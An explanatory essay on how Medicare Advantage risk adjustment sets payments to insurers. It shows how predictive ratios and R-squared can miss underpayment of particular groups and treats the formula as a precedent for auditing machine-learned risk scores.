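# Medicare Advantage risk adjustment as a precedent for auditing AI risk scores

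## How Medicare pays private insurers by risk score

Medicare is the US public health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities or permanent kidney failure. Members can choose between two forms of coverage. Under traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals a set rate for each service. Under Medicare Advantage, a private insurer covers the member, and the government pays the insurer a monthly amount fixed in advance, regardless of how much care the member then uses. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, counts 35.5 million Medicare Advantage members in 2026, or 55 percent of the people eligible to join (MedPAC, 2026).

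The monthly amount varies by member. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, gives each member a risk score, which expresses the person's expected medical spending relative to the national average. CMS pays the insurer more for members with higher scores, a practice called risk adjustment. Payments to Medicare Advantage insurers, which are adjusted this way, will total about $615 billion in 2026, according to MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026).

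CMS has used health-based scores to set payments to insurers since 2000, and it has published figures on how well each version of its formula predicts. Insurers and hospitals now have machine-learned scores for similar purposes. Whoever audits those scores has to decide, as Medicare has had to since then, whether to first check how closely a score predicts for individuals or look for errors against particular groups of people.

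### Why a flat payment rewards enrolling the healthy

Each year an insurer submits a bid, the amount it says it needs to cover a member of average health. CMS compares the bid with a benchmark, a ceiling that starts from 95 to 115 percent of traditional Medicare's projected spending per person in the county. Nearly all insurers bid below the benchmark. CMS pays these insurers their bid as a base rate, plus a rebate of 50 to 70 percent of the difference, which goes mainly to extra benefits and lower charges for members.

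If CMS paid that same base rate for every member, the insurer's profit would depend heavily on who signed up, because medical spending is very unequal. According to CMS's 2024 report to Congress, *Risk Adjustment in Medicare Advantage*, the highest-spending tenth of people account for around 60 percent of the total. Among people aged 65 and over without Medicaid, the state and federal programme for people on low incomes, the cheapest tenth cost an average of $43 in the year and the most expensive tenth cost an average of $67,768.

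An insurer can't predict where each applicant will fall in that range, but it knows that a person with heart failure is more likely to fall near the top. It can act on that knowledge without rejecting anyone. CMS gives the example of an insurer that sets high copayments for specialist visits so that people who need specialists enrol elsewhere. Attracting profitable members or deterring unprofitable ones is called risk selection. It can also happen by chance. If an insurer paid at a flat rate happened to draw mostly sick members, it would have trouble staying in business however well it managed their care.

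Risk adjustment removes the predictable part of what an insurer gains by enrolling healthier people. If Medicare raises the payment for each heart failure patient by the average added cost of the condition, insurers have no reason to avoid these patients as a group. They still have an incentive to avoid people whose costs the score predictably underestimates.

### From 74,000 diagnosis codes to one number

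The formula that CMS uses is the CMS-HCC model (HCC stands for hierarchical condition category). At bottom it is a linear regression. Johnson (2026), in *Accuracy of Medicare Advantage risk adjustment at the plan level*, a MedPAC presentation, writes it in one line, which in words comes to:

*annual spending = weights × medical conditions + weights × demographic characteristics*

CMS estimates the weights using data from people in traditional Medicare, because it has their complete spending and diagnosis records. The weights now in use come from about 29 million people's diagnoses in 2018 and their spending in 2019. The years differ because the model is prospective, meaning that it uses one year's diagnoses to predict the next year's spending. Appendicitis, for example, is expensive in the year it happens, but surgery usually cures it, so it adds nothing to the score.

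Most of the work of designing the formula is deciding what counts as a condition. American clinicians record diagnoses using about 74,000 codes. CMS sorts these into some 1,700 narrow diagnostic groups, then sorts the groups into 266 broader categories of diseases that are similar clinically and in cost. Only 115 of the categories affect payment, and they contain 7,770 codes, roughly a tenth of the total. The other categories cover vague symptoms, minor complaints such as muscle strain, illnesses that pass, and conditions such as osteoarthritis where doctors have a lot of discretion over what to treat or record. CMS acknowledges that dropping discretionary codes can lower predictive power, but accepts the loss because insurers could otherwise raise their scores by recording more of those codes.

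When a patient has several diagnoses in the same family of diseases, CMS pays the insurer only for the most severe one. In the coronary artery family, heart attack ranks highest, followed by unstable angina, ordinary angina and hardened arteries. CMS also constrains the regression so that no condition has a negative weight and no severe condition has a smaller weight than a milder one in its family. Otherwise an insurer could lose money by recording a true diagnosis.

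CMS adds a separate amount for each unrelated disease, so a man with heart disease, stroke and cancer has three amounts added. Some pairs of diseases, such as diabetes and heart failure, cost more together than the sum of their separate costs, so CMS adds an extra amount, called an interaction term, for having both. It also adds an amount for the number of conditions, as the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 requires. For people living in the community, this amount starts at five payment conditions and stops growing at ten, because CMS found that further steps lowered the weights on the diseases themselves in some parts of the model.

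Age and sex also contribute to the score and account for some of the cost of diseases outside the 115 categories. All these weights differ by segment, or type of member. Six segments cover people in the community, divided by whether they qualify for Medicare through age or disability and whether they have no, partial or full Medicaid benefits. A seventh covers people in long-term institutional care, who cost about twice as much on average ($22,916 against $10,718 in 2019). The eighth covers people without a full year of earlier records, so it uses only demographic facts.

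### One patient, from diagnosis to payment

CMS illustrates the arithmetic with a hypothetical 74-year-old man who lives in the community and has full Medicaid benefits. Over a year, hospitals and doctors give him eight diagnosis codes: one for type 2 diabetes with complications, two for heart failure, and one each for a heart attack, unstable angina, a cough, a bruised hand and a sprained wrist.

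The two heart failure codes fall into one category and the bruise and sprain into another, which leaves six categories. Cough and minor injuries carry no payment, and the heart attack overrides the angina. The remaining payment conditions are diabetes, heart failure and the heart attack, plus the interaction between diabetes and heart failure. Three conditions are too few for the count supplement.

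| Component | Predicted spending | Score weight |
|---|---:|---:|
| Man aged 70–74 | $6,512 | 0.626 |
| Diabetes with chronic complications | $1,938 | 0.186 |
| Heart failure | $4,220 | 0.406 |
| Heart attack | $5,128 | 0.493 |
| Diabetes and heart failure together | $1,905 | 0.183 |
| Angina, cough, hand and wrist injuries | $0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **$19,703** | **1.894** |

Each figure in the second column is the figure in the first divided by $10,402.85, the average predicted spending for the population. A score of 1.894 therefore means CMS expects him to cost almost 1.9 times the average.

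A single code can change a score substantially. If no doctor had recorded the man's diabetes that year, his score would have lost both the diabetes weight and the interaction, and fallen by about a fifth, to 1.525, with no change in his health.

The amount a diagnosis adds also depends on the enrollee's segment. In Johnson's example of a woman of the same age without Medicaid benefits, the same diabetes category adds $1,753 instead of $1,938. She also has a vascular disease, which brings her predicted spending to $10,727 and her risk score to 1.016, close to the average.

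Two adjustments separate the raw score from the payment. Average scores in traditional Medicare have drifted since CMS estimated the weights, so it divides by a normalisation factor to bring the average back to 1.0. For 2027 that factor is 1.079, according to Rajan (2026), in *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Risk Adjustment Implementation Information*, a CMS memo to insurers. CMS then takes off 5.9 percent, the minimum cut that the law requires, because Medicare Advantage insurers record diagnoses more fully than doctors in traditional Medicare do. For the man in the example:

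*1.894 ÷ 1.079 = 1.755, and 1.755 × 0.941 = 1.652*

Suppose the insurer's base rate is a round $1,000 a month. It would receive about $1,652 a month for him before any rebate, or some $19,800 a year, where a flat payment would have brought $12,000. (The annual figure lies close to the predicted $19,703 only by accident. The prediction is in 2019 dollars and the base rate is invented.)

In practice, CMS pays in stages. It bases payments from January 2027 on diagnoses from July 2025 to June 2026. Around the middle of 2027, it recalculates using diagnoses from all of 2026 and corrects what it has already paid.

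### Measuring whether the formula works

Four measures recur in the research on risk adjustment, and three invented people are enough to define them.

| Member | Predicted spending | Actual spending | Residual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | $4,000 | $2,000 | −$2,000 |
| B | $8,000 | $7,000 | −$1,000 |
| C | $12,000 | $21,000 | +$9,000 |
| **Total** | **$24,000** | **$30,000** | **+$6,000** |

A *residual* is one person's actual spending minus predicted spending. C's is large and positive: C cost $9,000 more than the formula predicted.

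The *predictive ratio* is a group's total predicted spending divided by its total actual spending, here 24,000 ÷ 30,000, or 0.80. A ratio of 1 means that the formula predicts the group's total correctly, and a ratio below 1 means that the group is underpaid. *Net compensation* is the group's average predicted spending minus its average actual spending, here $8,000 − $10,000, or −$2,000 per person. Underpayment makes net compensation negative but residuals positive, which is a common source of confusion.

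*R-squared*, or individual fit, is the share of the variation in spending between people that the formula explains. The squared residuals add up to 86 million, and the squared differences between each person's spending and the $10,000 average add up to 194 million, so R-squared is 1 − 86/194, or about 0.56. A formula that predicted everyone's spending perfectly would score 1, and one that predicted the average for everyone would score 0.

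The invented formula ranks A, B and C in the right order and has an R-squared far above anything Medicare has achieved, yet it underpays the group by a fifth. CMS uses the predictive ratio as its primary measure and reports R-squared only as supplementary information, because an insurer covers large pools of people and errors on individuals can cancel out. Johnson takes the same view from the insurer's side, arguing that accurate payment depends on whether the errors balance across a plan's members.

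CMS calculates its predictive ratios on people in traditional Medicare, so a group that appears underpaid may not be underpaid for a private insurer. The insurer may spend a different amount on similar patients because it negotiates its own prices and controls the use of care. An insurer can also be underpaid for one group but generously paid overall. MedPAC estimates that Medicare will spend 14 percent more on Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare. Even so, an insurer can have good reason to avoid a group on which it loses money.

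### How good the individual fit is

From 1985 to 1999, Medicare adjusted its payments to private health plans for little more than age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and residence in an institution. These factors explained less than 1 percent of the variation in spending (R-squared of 0.0077). A plan received about the same payment for two people of the same age and sex, even if one was healthy and the other gravely ill. Researchers found at the time that the plans' members were healthier than people in traditional Medicare, and that the arrangement raised Medicare's total spending, although it was meant to save 5 percent.

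In 2000 CMS added the most serious main diagnosis from any hospital stay in the previous year, and R-squared rose to 0.055. As a side effect, insurers whose doctors kept patients out of hospital received less for those patients, because they looked healthy on paper. The first CMS-HCC model, in 2004, added diagnoses from doctors' offices and outpatient clinics, and R-squared rose to 0.0976. CMS measured all three formulas on the same sample of patients from 1999 and 2000, so their R-squared values can be compared directly.

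Progress since then has been slower. It is also harder to track, because CMS has changed the sample several times and now reports results separately for each segment. In the 2024 model, R-squared across the six community segments ranges from 0.1159, for older people with partial Medicaid benefits, to 0.1889, for disabled people with full Medicaid benefits. It is 0.1355 for older people without Medicaid, who make up 73 percent of the sample.

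People who say the CMS-HCC model has good individual fit mean that it is good compared with earlier formulas. In its largest segment, the model leaves about 86 percent of the variation in spending unexplained. No one could predict some of that variation, such as spending after a car accident, from last year's diagnoses. CMS quotes the American Academy of Actuaries as saying that predicting spending for individual risks is "both impossible and unnecessary". That is a fair defence where the variation is due to chance, but a weaker one where it correlates with something an insurer can observe. CMS itself says that the old demographic formula left considerable room for risk selection for this reason.

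CMS will keep using the 2024 model for 2027. It had proposed to re-estimate the weights using diagnoses from 2023 and spending from 2024. CMS dropped the proposal in its *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026) so that insurers would have more time to adjust, since the 2024 model had only finished phasing in in 2026. Payments in 2027 will be based on the relative costs of diseases in 2019, although CMS had told Congress that its models predict less accurately as they age.

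### AI risk scores

Here, an AI risk score means a score that a machine-learned model produces and someone uses to pay, price, prioritise or refuse. The CMS-HCC model doesn't qualify, because clinicians and economists chose its categories by hand. Anyone can add up a patient's score from its published weights. A machine-learned model is fitted to patterns in the data, often among far more variables. It may predict better, but people may also find it harder to interpret, as Johnson observes of complex models in general.

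CMS (2025) said it was exploring a next-generation risk adjustment model that could use artificial intelligence and new sources of data, and Johnson lists machine learning among the ways to improve the current formula's fit. Some proposals would also change the inputs, such as an "inferred risk" model, in which CMS would estimate how sick members are from the care they use instead of from their diagnoses. Fiedler (2026), of the Brookings Institution, warned CMS in a comment letter that such a model would probably need a rich set of measures of care to predict as well as the current formula. Insurers would then have strong reasons, he wrote, to encourage whichever services raised the score, whether or not patients needed them. He thought this would be worse than the current gaming of diagnoses, most of which doesn't affect patient care, and preferred adding a few carefully chosen services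 to the existing model.

Hospitals and insurers can also use a score to choose patients for extra care. They rank patients by predicted cost or illness and offer those at the top extra help, such as a nurse to coordinate their treatment or more frequent appointments. For this use, the target variable, the outcome that the model learns to predict, needs as much scrutiny as the accuracy of the prediction. Medicare's formula predicts spending because the payment has to cover it. A programme for the sickest patients is meant to reach those with the greatest medical need, and people with the same need do not always have the same costs.

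The remaining use is limiting coverage, when an insurer relies on a score to help decide whether to approve a treatment or how long to keep paying for it. According to the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2024), CMS asked the public in January 2024 what data it should collect on Medicare Advantage, including data on care denials, appeals and the use of algorithms in coverage decisions. Errors in these scores harm patients more directly than errors in Medicare's payment formula, because a patient whose need is underestimated can lose treatment. If the payment formula underestimates a group's spending, the insurer loses money on those members and may or may not respond by serving them worse.

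## Why a formula that fits well overall can be wrong about a group

Chance errors cancel out across a large pool of members, but errors caused by something the formula omits do not. If the formula omits frailty, for example, its predictions will be too low for frail patients on average, and an insurer that enrols more of them will only lose more money. R-squared combines both kinds of error into one number. A predictive ratio can separate them if the analyst chooses the group well, but for some of the most obvious groups the ratio is the same however good or bad the formula is.

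### Groups that come out right by construction

CMS estimates the weights in its formula by least squares, the standard method for linear regression. Zink and Rose (2019), in *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending*, write the method as a search for the weights θ that minimise

*Σ (Y − θ₁X₁ − θ₂X₂ − …)²*

Here Y is a person's actual spending, each X is a fact about that person, and the sum is over everyone in the data. Most of the Xs are indicators, which equal 1 for people with a given condition and 0 for everyone else. The expression in brackets is the residual, so the method minimizes the sum of squared residuals.

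At the minimum, the slope of that sum with respect to each weight is zero. For the weight on diabetes, this condition reduces to

*Σ (diabetes indicator × residual) = 0*

The indicator removes everyone without diabetes from the sum. What remains is the residuals of people with diabetes, and they must add up to zero. Total predicted spending for these people therefore equals their total actual spending, and their predictive ratio is exactly 1. The same goes for every other group that has its own indicator. It also goes for the whole population if the formula includes an intercept, a constant that applies to everyone. (A complete set of age and sex cells has the same effect, because everyone falls into exactly one cell.)

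A ratio of 1 for a group that has its own indicator in the formula is not evidence that the formula is accurate. If CMS added an indicator for people born on a Tuesday, the new formula would have a ratio of 1 for them too.

Groups without an indicator have no such guarantee. Suppose that 100 people have diabetes and are otherwise alike, except that 20 of them are frail and cost $18,000 each, while the other 80 cost $8,000 each. A formula with an indicator for diabetes but none for frailty predicts the average, $10,000, for all 100. Its ratio of predicted to actual cost is 1 for people with diabetes as a whole, 0.56 for the frail ones and 1.25 for the rest.

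The guarantee also holds only for the data used to set the weights, and CMS calculates its published ratios on those same data. For the 25 groups of diseases in the 2024 model, the ratios run from 0.993 for injuries to 1.007 for cognitive disorders, which CMS describes as "near perfect predictive accuracy". The ratios are this close to 1 mostly because the diseases are in the formula. They can differ from 1 because CMS pools several categories in each group and constrains some of the weights.

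The categories whose weights CMS constrained are more informative. CMS required diabetes with severe acute complications to have the same weight as milder diabetes, and the severe category has a ratio of 0.850. It did the same with acute on chronic heart failure, which has a ratio of 0.863. Some of the milder categories that share those weights are overpaid. Such gaps can give insurers new reasons to select patients, according to *A critical review of the use of R2 in risk equalization research* (van de Ven and van Kleef, 2024). Risk equalization is the European name for risk adjustment.

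A formula needs to be tested on groups that it doesn't use, an approach that van de Ven and van Kleef favour. CMS concedes that its own model may predict badly for smaller groups defined by characteristics that the model leaves out. Such tests are often difficult because they require health information that the formula lacks. The Dutch study *Risk equalization in competitive health insurance markets* obtained this information by linking insurance records for 16.6 million people to a health survey. It then checked 28 groups in which people in good or poor health were overrepresented.

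Even for a well-chosen group, the ratio should be reported with the gap in dollars. CMS typically regards a ratio between 0.90 and 1.10 as reasonably accurate. For patients who cost $3,000 a year, a ratio of 0.90 means a loss of $300 each. A ratio of 0.95 looks better, but for patients who cost $40,000 a year it means a loss of $2,000 each. Van de Ven and van Kleef prefer the monetary gap for this reason.

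### How little a group's loss moves R-squared

Suppose a formula underpays 5 percent of an insurer's members by $3,800 each and overpays everyone else by $200. The errors cancel out overall, since 5 percent of $3,800 and 95 percent of $200 are both $190. Suppose also that spending has a standard deviation of $20,000, or a variance of 400 million.

Each person's residual is the average error for their group plus a remainder that averages zero within the group. The mean squared error is then the average squared remainder plus the average squared group error, and the group part is

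*0.05 × 3,800² + 0.95 × 200² = 722,000 + 38,000 = 760,000*

An analyst could remove both errors by adding $3,800 to every prediction in the small group and subtracting $200 from all the others. Mean squared error would fall by 760,000, or 0.19 percent of the variance, so R-squared would rise from, say, 13.00 to 13.19 percent. But an insurer with 20,000 members would stop losing $3.8 million a year on the 1,000 in the small group.

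In general, if a formula underpays a share *p* of members by an average of *d* and is right overall, the correction adds to R-squared

*p ÷ (1 − p) × (d ÷ standard deviation)²*

If the underpaid group were 1 percent of members instead of 5, with the same loss of $3,800 each, the gain would be less than 0.04 percentage points. (Refitting the whole formula with an indicator for the group gains at least this much, and more if the other variables partly predict who belongs to it.)

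Squaring errors gives extreme cases more weight. Van de Ven and van Kleef point out that one person with a loss of €1 million adds as much to the variance as a million people who each lose €1,000. One unforeseeable loss can therefore count as much as predictable losses on a million patients.

They also describe a Dutch case in which adding socioeconomic variables to the formula eliminated the predictable profits and losses on socioeconomic groups. R-squared barely rose, from 0.3438 to 0.3440, so a regulator checking only overall fit would have seen almost no improvement.

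The same thing can happen when analysts choose a formula's variables. Rose and McGuire (2018), in *Limitations of P-Values and R2 for Stepwise Regression Building*, built a formula like Medicare's in steps, using the records of 4 million privately insured people. Without any categories for mental illness or substance use, the formula had an R-squared of 13.1 percent and underpaid for people with those disorders by $2,822 each, a quarter of what their care cost. Adding two categories for mental illness raised R-squared by only 2 percent of its value but reduced the underpayment by 31 percent. Adding two for substance use left R-squared unchanged and reduced the underpayment by another 11 percent. An analyst who kept only the variables that raised R-squared would have left substance use out.

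Analysts can also force a formula to fit an outside group without adding an indicator for that group. This lowers R-squared, because least squares already achieves the highest value possible with a given set of variables. Withagen-Koster, van Kleef and Eijkenaar (2020), in *Incorporating self-reported health measures in risk equalization through constrained regression*, found that R-squared fell very little when they did this for groups defined by people's own reports of their health. Zink and Rose report that the formula's treatment of a group improved by as much as 98 percent while overall fit fell by about 4 percent.

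### Why expensive patients always look underpaid

Checking for underpayment among patients who turned out to be expensive is misleading, because even the best possible predictions will be lower than their costs. Suppose 100 people each have a one in ten chance of a hospital stay costing $100,000, and no other costs. The best possible prediction for each of them is $10,000. If ten go into hospital, the predictive ratio (predicted cost divided by actual cost) for those ten is 0.10. Yet no insurer had a reason to avoid them, because nobody knew in advance who they would be.

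For any given spread of costs, the size of this effect depends on R-squared. Let P be the prediction and Y the actual cost, and suppose that the predictions are calibrated, meaning that people with the same prediction cost that amount on average. Then Y is P plus an error that is uncorrelated with P, from which it follows that

*covariance(P, Y) = variance(P)*

*R-squared = variance(P) ÷ variance(Y)*

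The best-fitting straight line for estimating the prediction (P) from actual cost (Y) has a slope of covariance(P, Y) ÷ variance(Y). By the first equation, covariance(P, Y) equals variance(P), so the slope is variance(P) ÷ variance(Y), which is R-squared.

With an R-squared of 0.13, patients who cost $50,000 more than average had predictions only about $6,500 above average. If the average is $10,000, these patients cost $60,000 and the formula predicted about $16,500, a ratio of 0.275. People who cost nothing had predictions of about $8,700. These estimates multiply each group's difference from the average cost by 0.13, which is exact when predictions and outcomes follow normal distributions, as in an example in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015). Medical spending is far more skewed, so the $6,500 is an approximation, but the direction of the error doesn't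 depend on the distribution. Unless a calibrated forecast is perfect, its predictions for high-cost patients will be too low on average, for any cutoff for "high" within the range that chance affects.

Medicare's data follow this pattern. When CMS sorted people into deciles by actual spending, its 2020 model overpredicted for the eight lowest deciles and underpredicted for the top two. CMS calls this "almost inevitable" and instead sorts people by predicted spending, to see whether those with high predictions later have high costs. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends the same procedure for forecasts in general, grouping them by prediction and then averaging the outcomes in each group.

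Judging forecasts by extreme outcomes also rewards exaggeration. Lerch and colleagues simulated outcomes with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and compared three forecasts.

| Forecast | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5 percent of outcomes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best possible with the information available | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| The average, for every case | 0.99 | 4.30 |
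| Best possible, plus 2.5 every time | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The inflated forecast is the most accurate for the extreme cases, even though it is by far the least accurate overall. A regulator who tuned a payment formula to the patients with the highest actual costs would tend to overpay for everyone.

Researchers can still compare formulas on high-cost patients if each formula has to pick out the same number of people, because a formula then can't improve its result by inflating every prediction. Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues (2026), in *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare*, made this comparison between the CMS-HCC model and Franklin, a machine-learned model that uses the same inputs. Among the fifth of people who turned out to cost the most, Franklin picked out 47 percent and the CMS-HCC model 44 percent. The comparison ranks the two models, but it doesn't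 show that either underpays anyone.

To detect underpayment that an insurer could exploit, an analyst has to group members by what the insurer can know before the year begins, such as an existing diagnosis, disability or past spending. Van Kleef, Reuser and colleagues (2024) argue in *A framework for ex-ante evaluation of the potential effects of risk equalization* that incentives to select patients come from the gap between the payment and the cost that the insurer or the patient can expect. They therefore favour groups defined in an earlier period. If such a group is large enough, its average actual cost is a reasonable estimate of what the insurer could have expected.

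People who were expensive last year are a proper test group, but people who were expensive this year are not, even though many people belong to both groups. Diagnoses need the same care with dates. A patient who learns in June that she has cancer was, in January, one of a much larger number of people at risk of it. If a formula predicts costs that are too low for people with newly diagnosed cancer, the shortfall may only reflect bad luck, which the payments for everyone else at risk already cover. A low ratio of predicted to actual costs is harder to explain this way for people who already had cancer in January.

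R-squared measures how closely payments match each person's actual costs, so it can be high even when a formula underpays for a group. Van Kleef and colleagues give the example of a system that ignores health but refunds half of each patient's actual cost. If premiums cover the other half at a flat rate, the gap between payment and cost is half what it would be under a flat payment. The squared gaps are a quarter as large, so R-squared is 0.75. But the insurer still loses $2,000 per person on a group that costs $4,000 more than average. Van de Ven and van Kleef report that the Dutch formula of 2016 had an R-squared of only 0.298 but removed 84 percent of the predictable profits and losses on the groups of interest, compared with 50 percent for the refund.

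### Right on average for the group, wrong within it

The demographic formula that Medicare used before 2000 shows why a group measure isn't enough either. It relied mainly on age and sex, so its predictive ratios for age and sex groups could be at or near 1, as CMS notes, even though it explained almost none of the variation in spending.

Suppose a formula pays for 1,000 women aged 70 to 74 by age and sex alone. Of these, 200 have a serious chronic illness and cost $30,000 each, and the other 800 cost $5,000 each. The formula pays the average, $10,000, for every woman, so an auditor who tested by age and sex would find a ratio of payments to costs of 1 and see nothing wrong. But an insurer that enrolled only the healthy women would make $5,000 on each, and one that attracted only the sick women would lose $20,000 on each.

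R-squared can reveal a problem of this kind without anyone having to name the group first. Let M be the best prediction that an insurer could make from everything it can know in advance. The payment formula's prediction P uses only part of that information. The errors in M are then unrelated to the gap between M and P, and the maximum R-squared, the one that M would achieve, exceeds the formula's by

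*average of (M − P)² ÷ variance(Y)*

If the maximum R-squared were 0.20, the formula's R-squared were 0.13 and the standard deviation of spending were $20,000, the average squared gap would be 7 percent of 400 million, or 28 million, which is a typical predictable error of about $5,300 per member. Correcting the loss on the 5 percent of members in the earlier example would close only 0.19 of the 7 percentage points between the formula's R-squared and the maximum. R-squared combines all the predictable gaps into one number, so it can't be used to tell which members have them.

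Nobody knows the maximum R-squared a formula can reach. Van de Ven and van Kleef cite estimates of around 0.20 to 0.25 from 1970s data, but recent formulas have reached 0.30 to 0.35. The maximum also depends on the population, the services covered and their prices. In one case, a large cut in the price of kidney dialysis lowered a formula's R-squared from about 0.25 to 0.20. The Dutch formula covers people of all ages and includes prescription drugs, so its higher R-squared doesn't show that it leaves insurers less to exploit than Medicare's does. Van de Ven and van Kleef also describe a simulation in which one formula had a higher R-squared than another on the same data but gave insurers stronger incentives for selection. This can happen partly because R-squared is based on squared errors, whereas an insurer's profit changes in direct proportion to the error.

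A model can also pass a group test too easily when analysts form the groups from the model's own scores. Ratios by tenths of predicted cost are among those CMS uses most, and they avoid the problem of sorting people by outcome. But Shenfeld and colleagues point out that any model can be calibrated to produce ratios near 1 in every tenth. In their comparison, the ratios for both Franklin and the CMS-HCC model were within about 3 percent of 1 in every tenth, but the models differed in how widely actual costs varied within a tenth. Among the people with the lowest predictions, the middle half of actual costs spanned $1,881 under the CMS-HCC model and $437 under Franklin. In the highest tenth, the spreads were nearly the same.

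Much of the difference comes from people with none of the conditions that affect payment, who make up 47 percent of Medicare's largest segment. The CMS-HCC model predicts their spending from age and sex alone, much as the old demographic formula did, so it has the same weakness for this group. Within the group, the correlation between people's predicted and actual cost ranks was 0.08 for the CMS-HCC model and 0.59 for Franklin. An insurer with ordinary diagnosis records could therefore find the people who cost less. Shenfeld and colleagues left out people who died during the year, but including them gave similar results. Franklin's R-squared for spending in dollars was only slightly higher than the CMS-HCC model's, at 0.121 against 0.110.

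Analysts who check too few groups can also end up choosing a worse formula. In one step of their exercise, Rose and McGuire removed the categories for kidney disease. The underpayment for people with mental illness and substance use disorders shrank by 2 percent, which made this the best formula on that measure. Someone judging by that group alone would have chosen it, and patients with kidney disease would have been worse off. The only sign of a problem was an 18 percent fall in R-squared, the other measure in the exercise.

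## What insurers do about patients they are underpaid for

An insurer that is underpaid for frail patients may do nothing about it, because the gap is small or because it has no cheap way to deter them. Even if it acts, the patients may find equally good care elsewhere. A predictive ratio can show that a gap exists, but researchers need evidence on plan design and on who joins and leaves to show that insurers respond to it, and evidence on care to show that patients are harmed.

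### Deterring people without refusing them

Medicare Advantage insurers must accept everyone who applies in the areas they serve, so economists expect them to select patients through how they design and market their plans. An insurer can raise copayments, leave a leading cancer centre out of its network, or aim its advertising at healthy people.

Frank, Glazer and McGuire (1998), in *Measuring Adverse Selection in Managed Health Care*, model an insurer that sets a "shadow price" for each service, which is the benefit a dollar of care must bring the patient before the plan will provide it. At a shadow price of $1, patients get all the care that is worth its cost, but at $3 they go without care that is worth $2 for every dollar spent. Ellis, Martins and Zhu (2017), in *Demand elasticities and service selection incentives among competing private health plans*, assume that the insurer enforces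 this price by contracting with doctors who recommend less treatment, so it doesn't need queues or paperwork.

A simplified version of their equations shows how an insurer would choose the price. For each person, let m be spending on a service, m̂ the spending that the person expects, and π the insurer's total profit on that person. Let n be the chance that a person joins, and φ the amount by which that chance rises with each dollar of expected benefit. Now suppose that the insurer cuts everyone's use of the service by 1 percent. It saves 1 percent of n × Σm. But each person expects to lose benefits worth q, the shadow price, for every dollar cut, so some people don't join, and the insurer forgoes 1 percent of φ × q × Σ(m̂ × π) in profit. At the most profitable price the two amounts are equal, which gives

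*q = n × Σm ÷ (φ × Σ(m̂ × π))*

If people's expectations are right on average, the shadow price is inversely proportional to average profit per person, with each person weighted by their expected use of the service. The insurer rations a service tightly when people can foresee using it and when the insurer loses money on those who expect to use it most. Ellis and McGuire (2007) call these properties predictability and predictiveness, and combine them with responsiveness of demand into an index of selection incentives for Medicare services.

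Suppose an insurer receives $10,500 for each of 100 people, 20 of whom have arthritis. Nobody can foresee an emergency, so everyone expects the same amount of emergency care, but people with arthritis know they will need specialists.

| Per person | 80 people without arthritis | 20 people with arthritis |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected emergency care | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Expected specialist care | $500 | $3,000 |
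| Payment | $10,500 | $10,500 |
| Profit | $2,000 | −$500 |

For emergency care, the weighted average profit is the ordinary average, $1,500. For specialist care, people with arthritis account for 60 percent of expected spending, so the weighted average is 0.4 × $2,000 − 0.6 × $500, or $500. The shadow price of specialist care is therefore three times that of emergency care. People without arthritis who need a specialist face the same restriction, because the insurer rations the service and not the patient. (The example holds profits fixed. In the full model they change as the insurer cuts care, so it has to solve for all services together.)

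### Why the best predictor can be the wrong payment

If every record were correct, paying insurers exactly $2,500 more for each person with an arthritis diagnosis would cover the cost that arthritis adds and remove the incentive. In *Optimal Risk Adjustment in Markets with Adverse Selection*, Glazer and McGuire (2017, first published in 2000) studied how a regulator should set payments when adverse selection distorts what plans offer. Their argument is strongest when the information in the payment formula imperfectly reflects what patients know about themselves.

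Suppose records show the diagnosis for 12 of the 20 people with arthritis and, by mistake, for 8 of the 80 without it. The 20 people with a recorded diagnosis cost $10,000 on average, and the other 80 cost $8,750. Least squares would set the weight at the difference, $1,250. The table compares that weight with two others, keeping the average payment at $10,500.

| Extra payment for the diagnosis | Average profit, people with arthritis | Average profit, everyone else | Shadow price of specialist care relative to emergency care |
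|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $0 | −$500 | $2,000 | 3 |
| $1,250 (best prediction) | $0 | $1,875 | 2 |
| $5,000 | $1,500 | $1,500 | 1 |

The best predictor removes only half of the excess shadow price. The diagnosis is coded for 60 percent of people with arthritis and 10 percent of people without it. Each extra dollar paid for the code therefore raises the expected payment for people with arthritis by only 50 cents more than for everyone else, so closing a $2,500 gap takes a $5,000 weight.

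That weight would fail the usual tests. With the insurer's $1,500 margin subtracted, the formula predicts $13,000 for people with the diagnosis on record, a predictive ratio of 1.30. Its R-squared is negative, so it predicts individual spending worse than a flat payment does. Only a test on people who really have arthritis, perhaps identified through a survey, would give a ratio of 1.

The solution assumes that insurers can't use the recorded diagnosis to choose members. If they could, they would make a $6,000 profit on each of the eight people with a mistaken diagnosis. A $5,000 weight would also reward insurers for recording arthritis more often.

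Ellis and colleagues tested several payment systems on claims from 73 large employers, covering 26 types of service. Compared with a flat payment, a formula based on the previous year's diagnoses reduced their measure of selection incentives by 43 percent. Using the current year's diagnoses gave a much higher R-squared but reduced incentives only slightly more, by 47 percent. Reinsurance, which refunded 80 percent of a person's costs above $60,000, had the highest R-squared of the three but reduced incentives least, by 32 percent. It removed much of the random variation in very large bills, so the remaining profits were more closely tied to services people could foresee using. The study simulated what would be profitable for insurers, and the employers' insurers were not operating under any of these systems.

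### Who joined after Medicare began paying for diagnoses

Medicare's switch to the CMS-HCC model in 2004 let researchers test whether enrolment changed when payments did. Brown, Duggan and colleagues, in *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?* (2014), predicted that insurers would stop avoiding people with diagnoses in the formula and start seeking people whose care cost less than their scores implied. The new formula could even raise Medicare's costs, because spending varies more among sick people than among healthy ones.

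They illustrate this with three people: a healthy one who costs 5, a cancer patient in remission who costs 6, and a cancer patient in chemotherapy who costs 13. Under a flat payment of 8, the insurer seeks out the healthy person, and Medicare overpays by 3. Under risk adjustment, the insurer receives 5 for the healthy person and 9.5 for either cancer patient, so it seeks out the patient in remission, and Medicare overpays by 3.5. The overpayment depends on how much the cancer patients' costs differ. If they cost 7 and 12, it falls to 2.5, which is less than under the flat payment.

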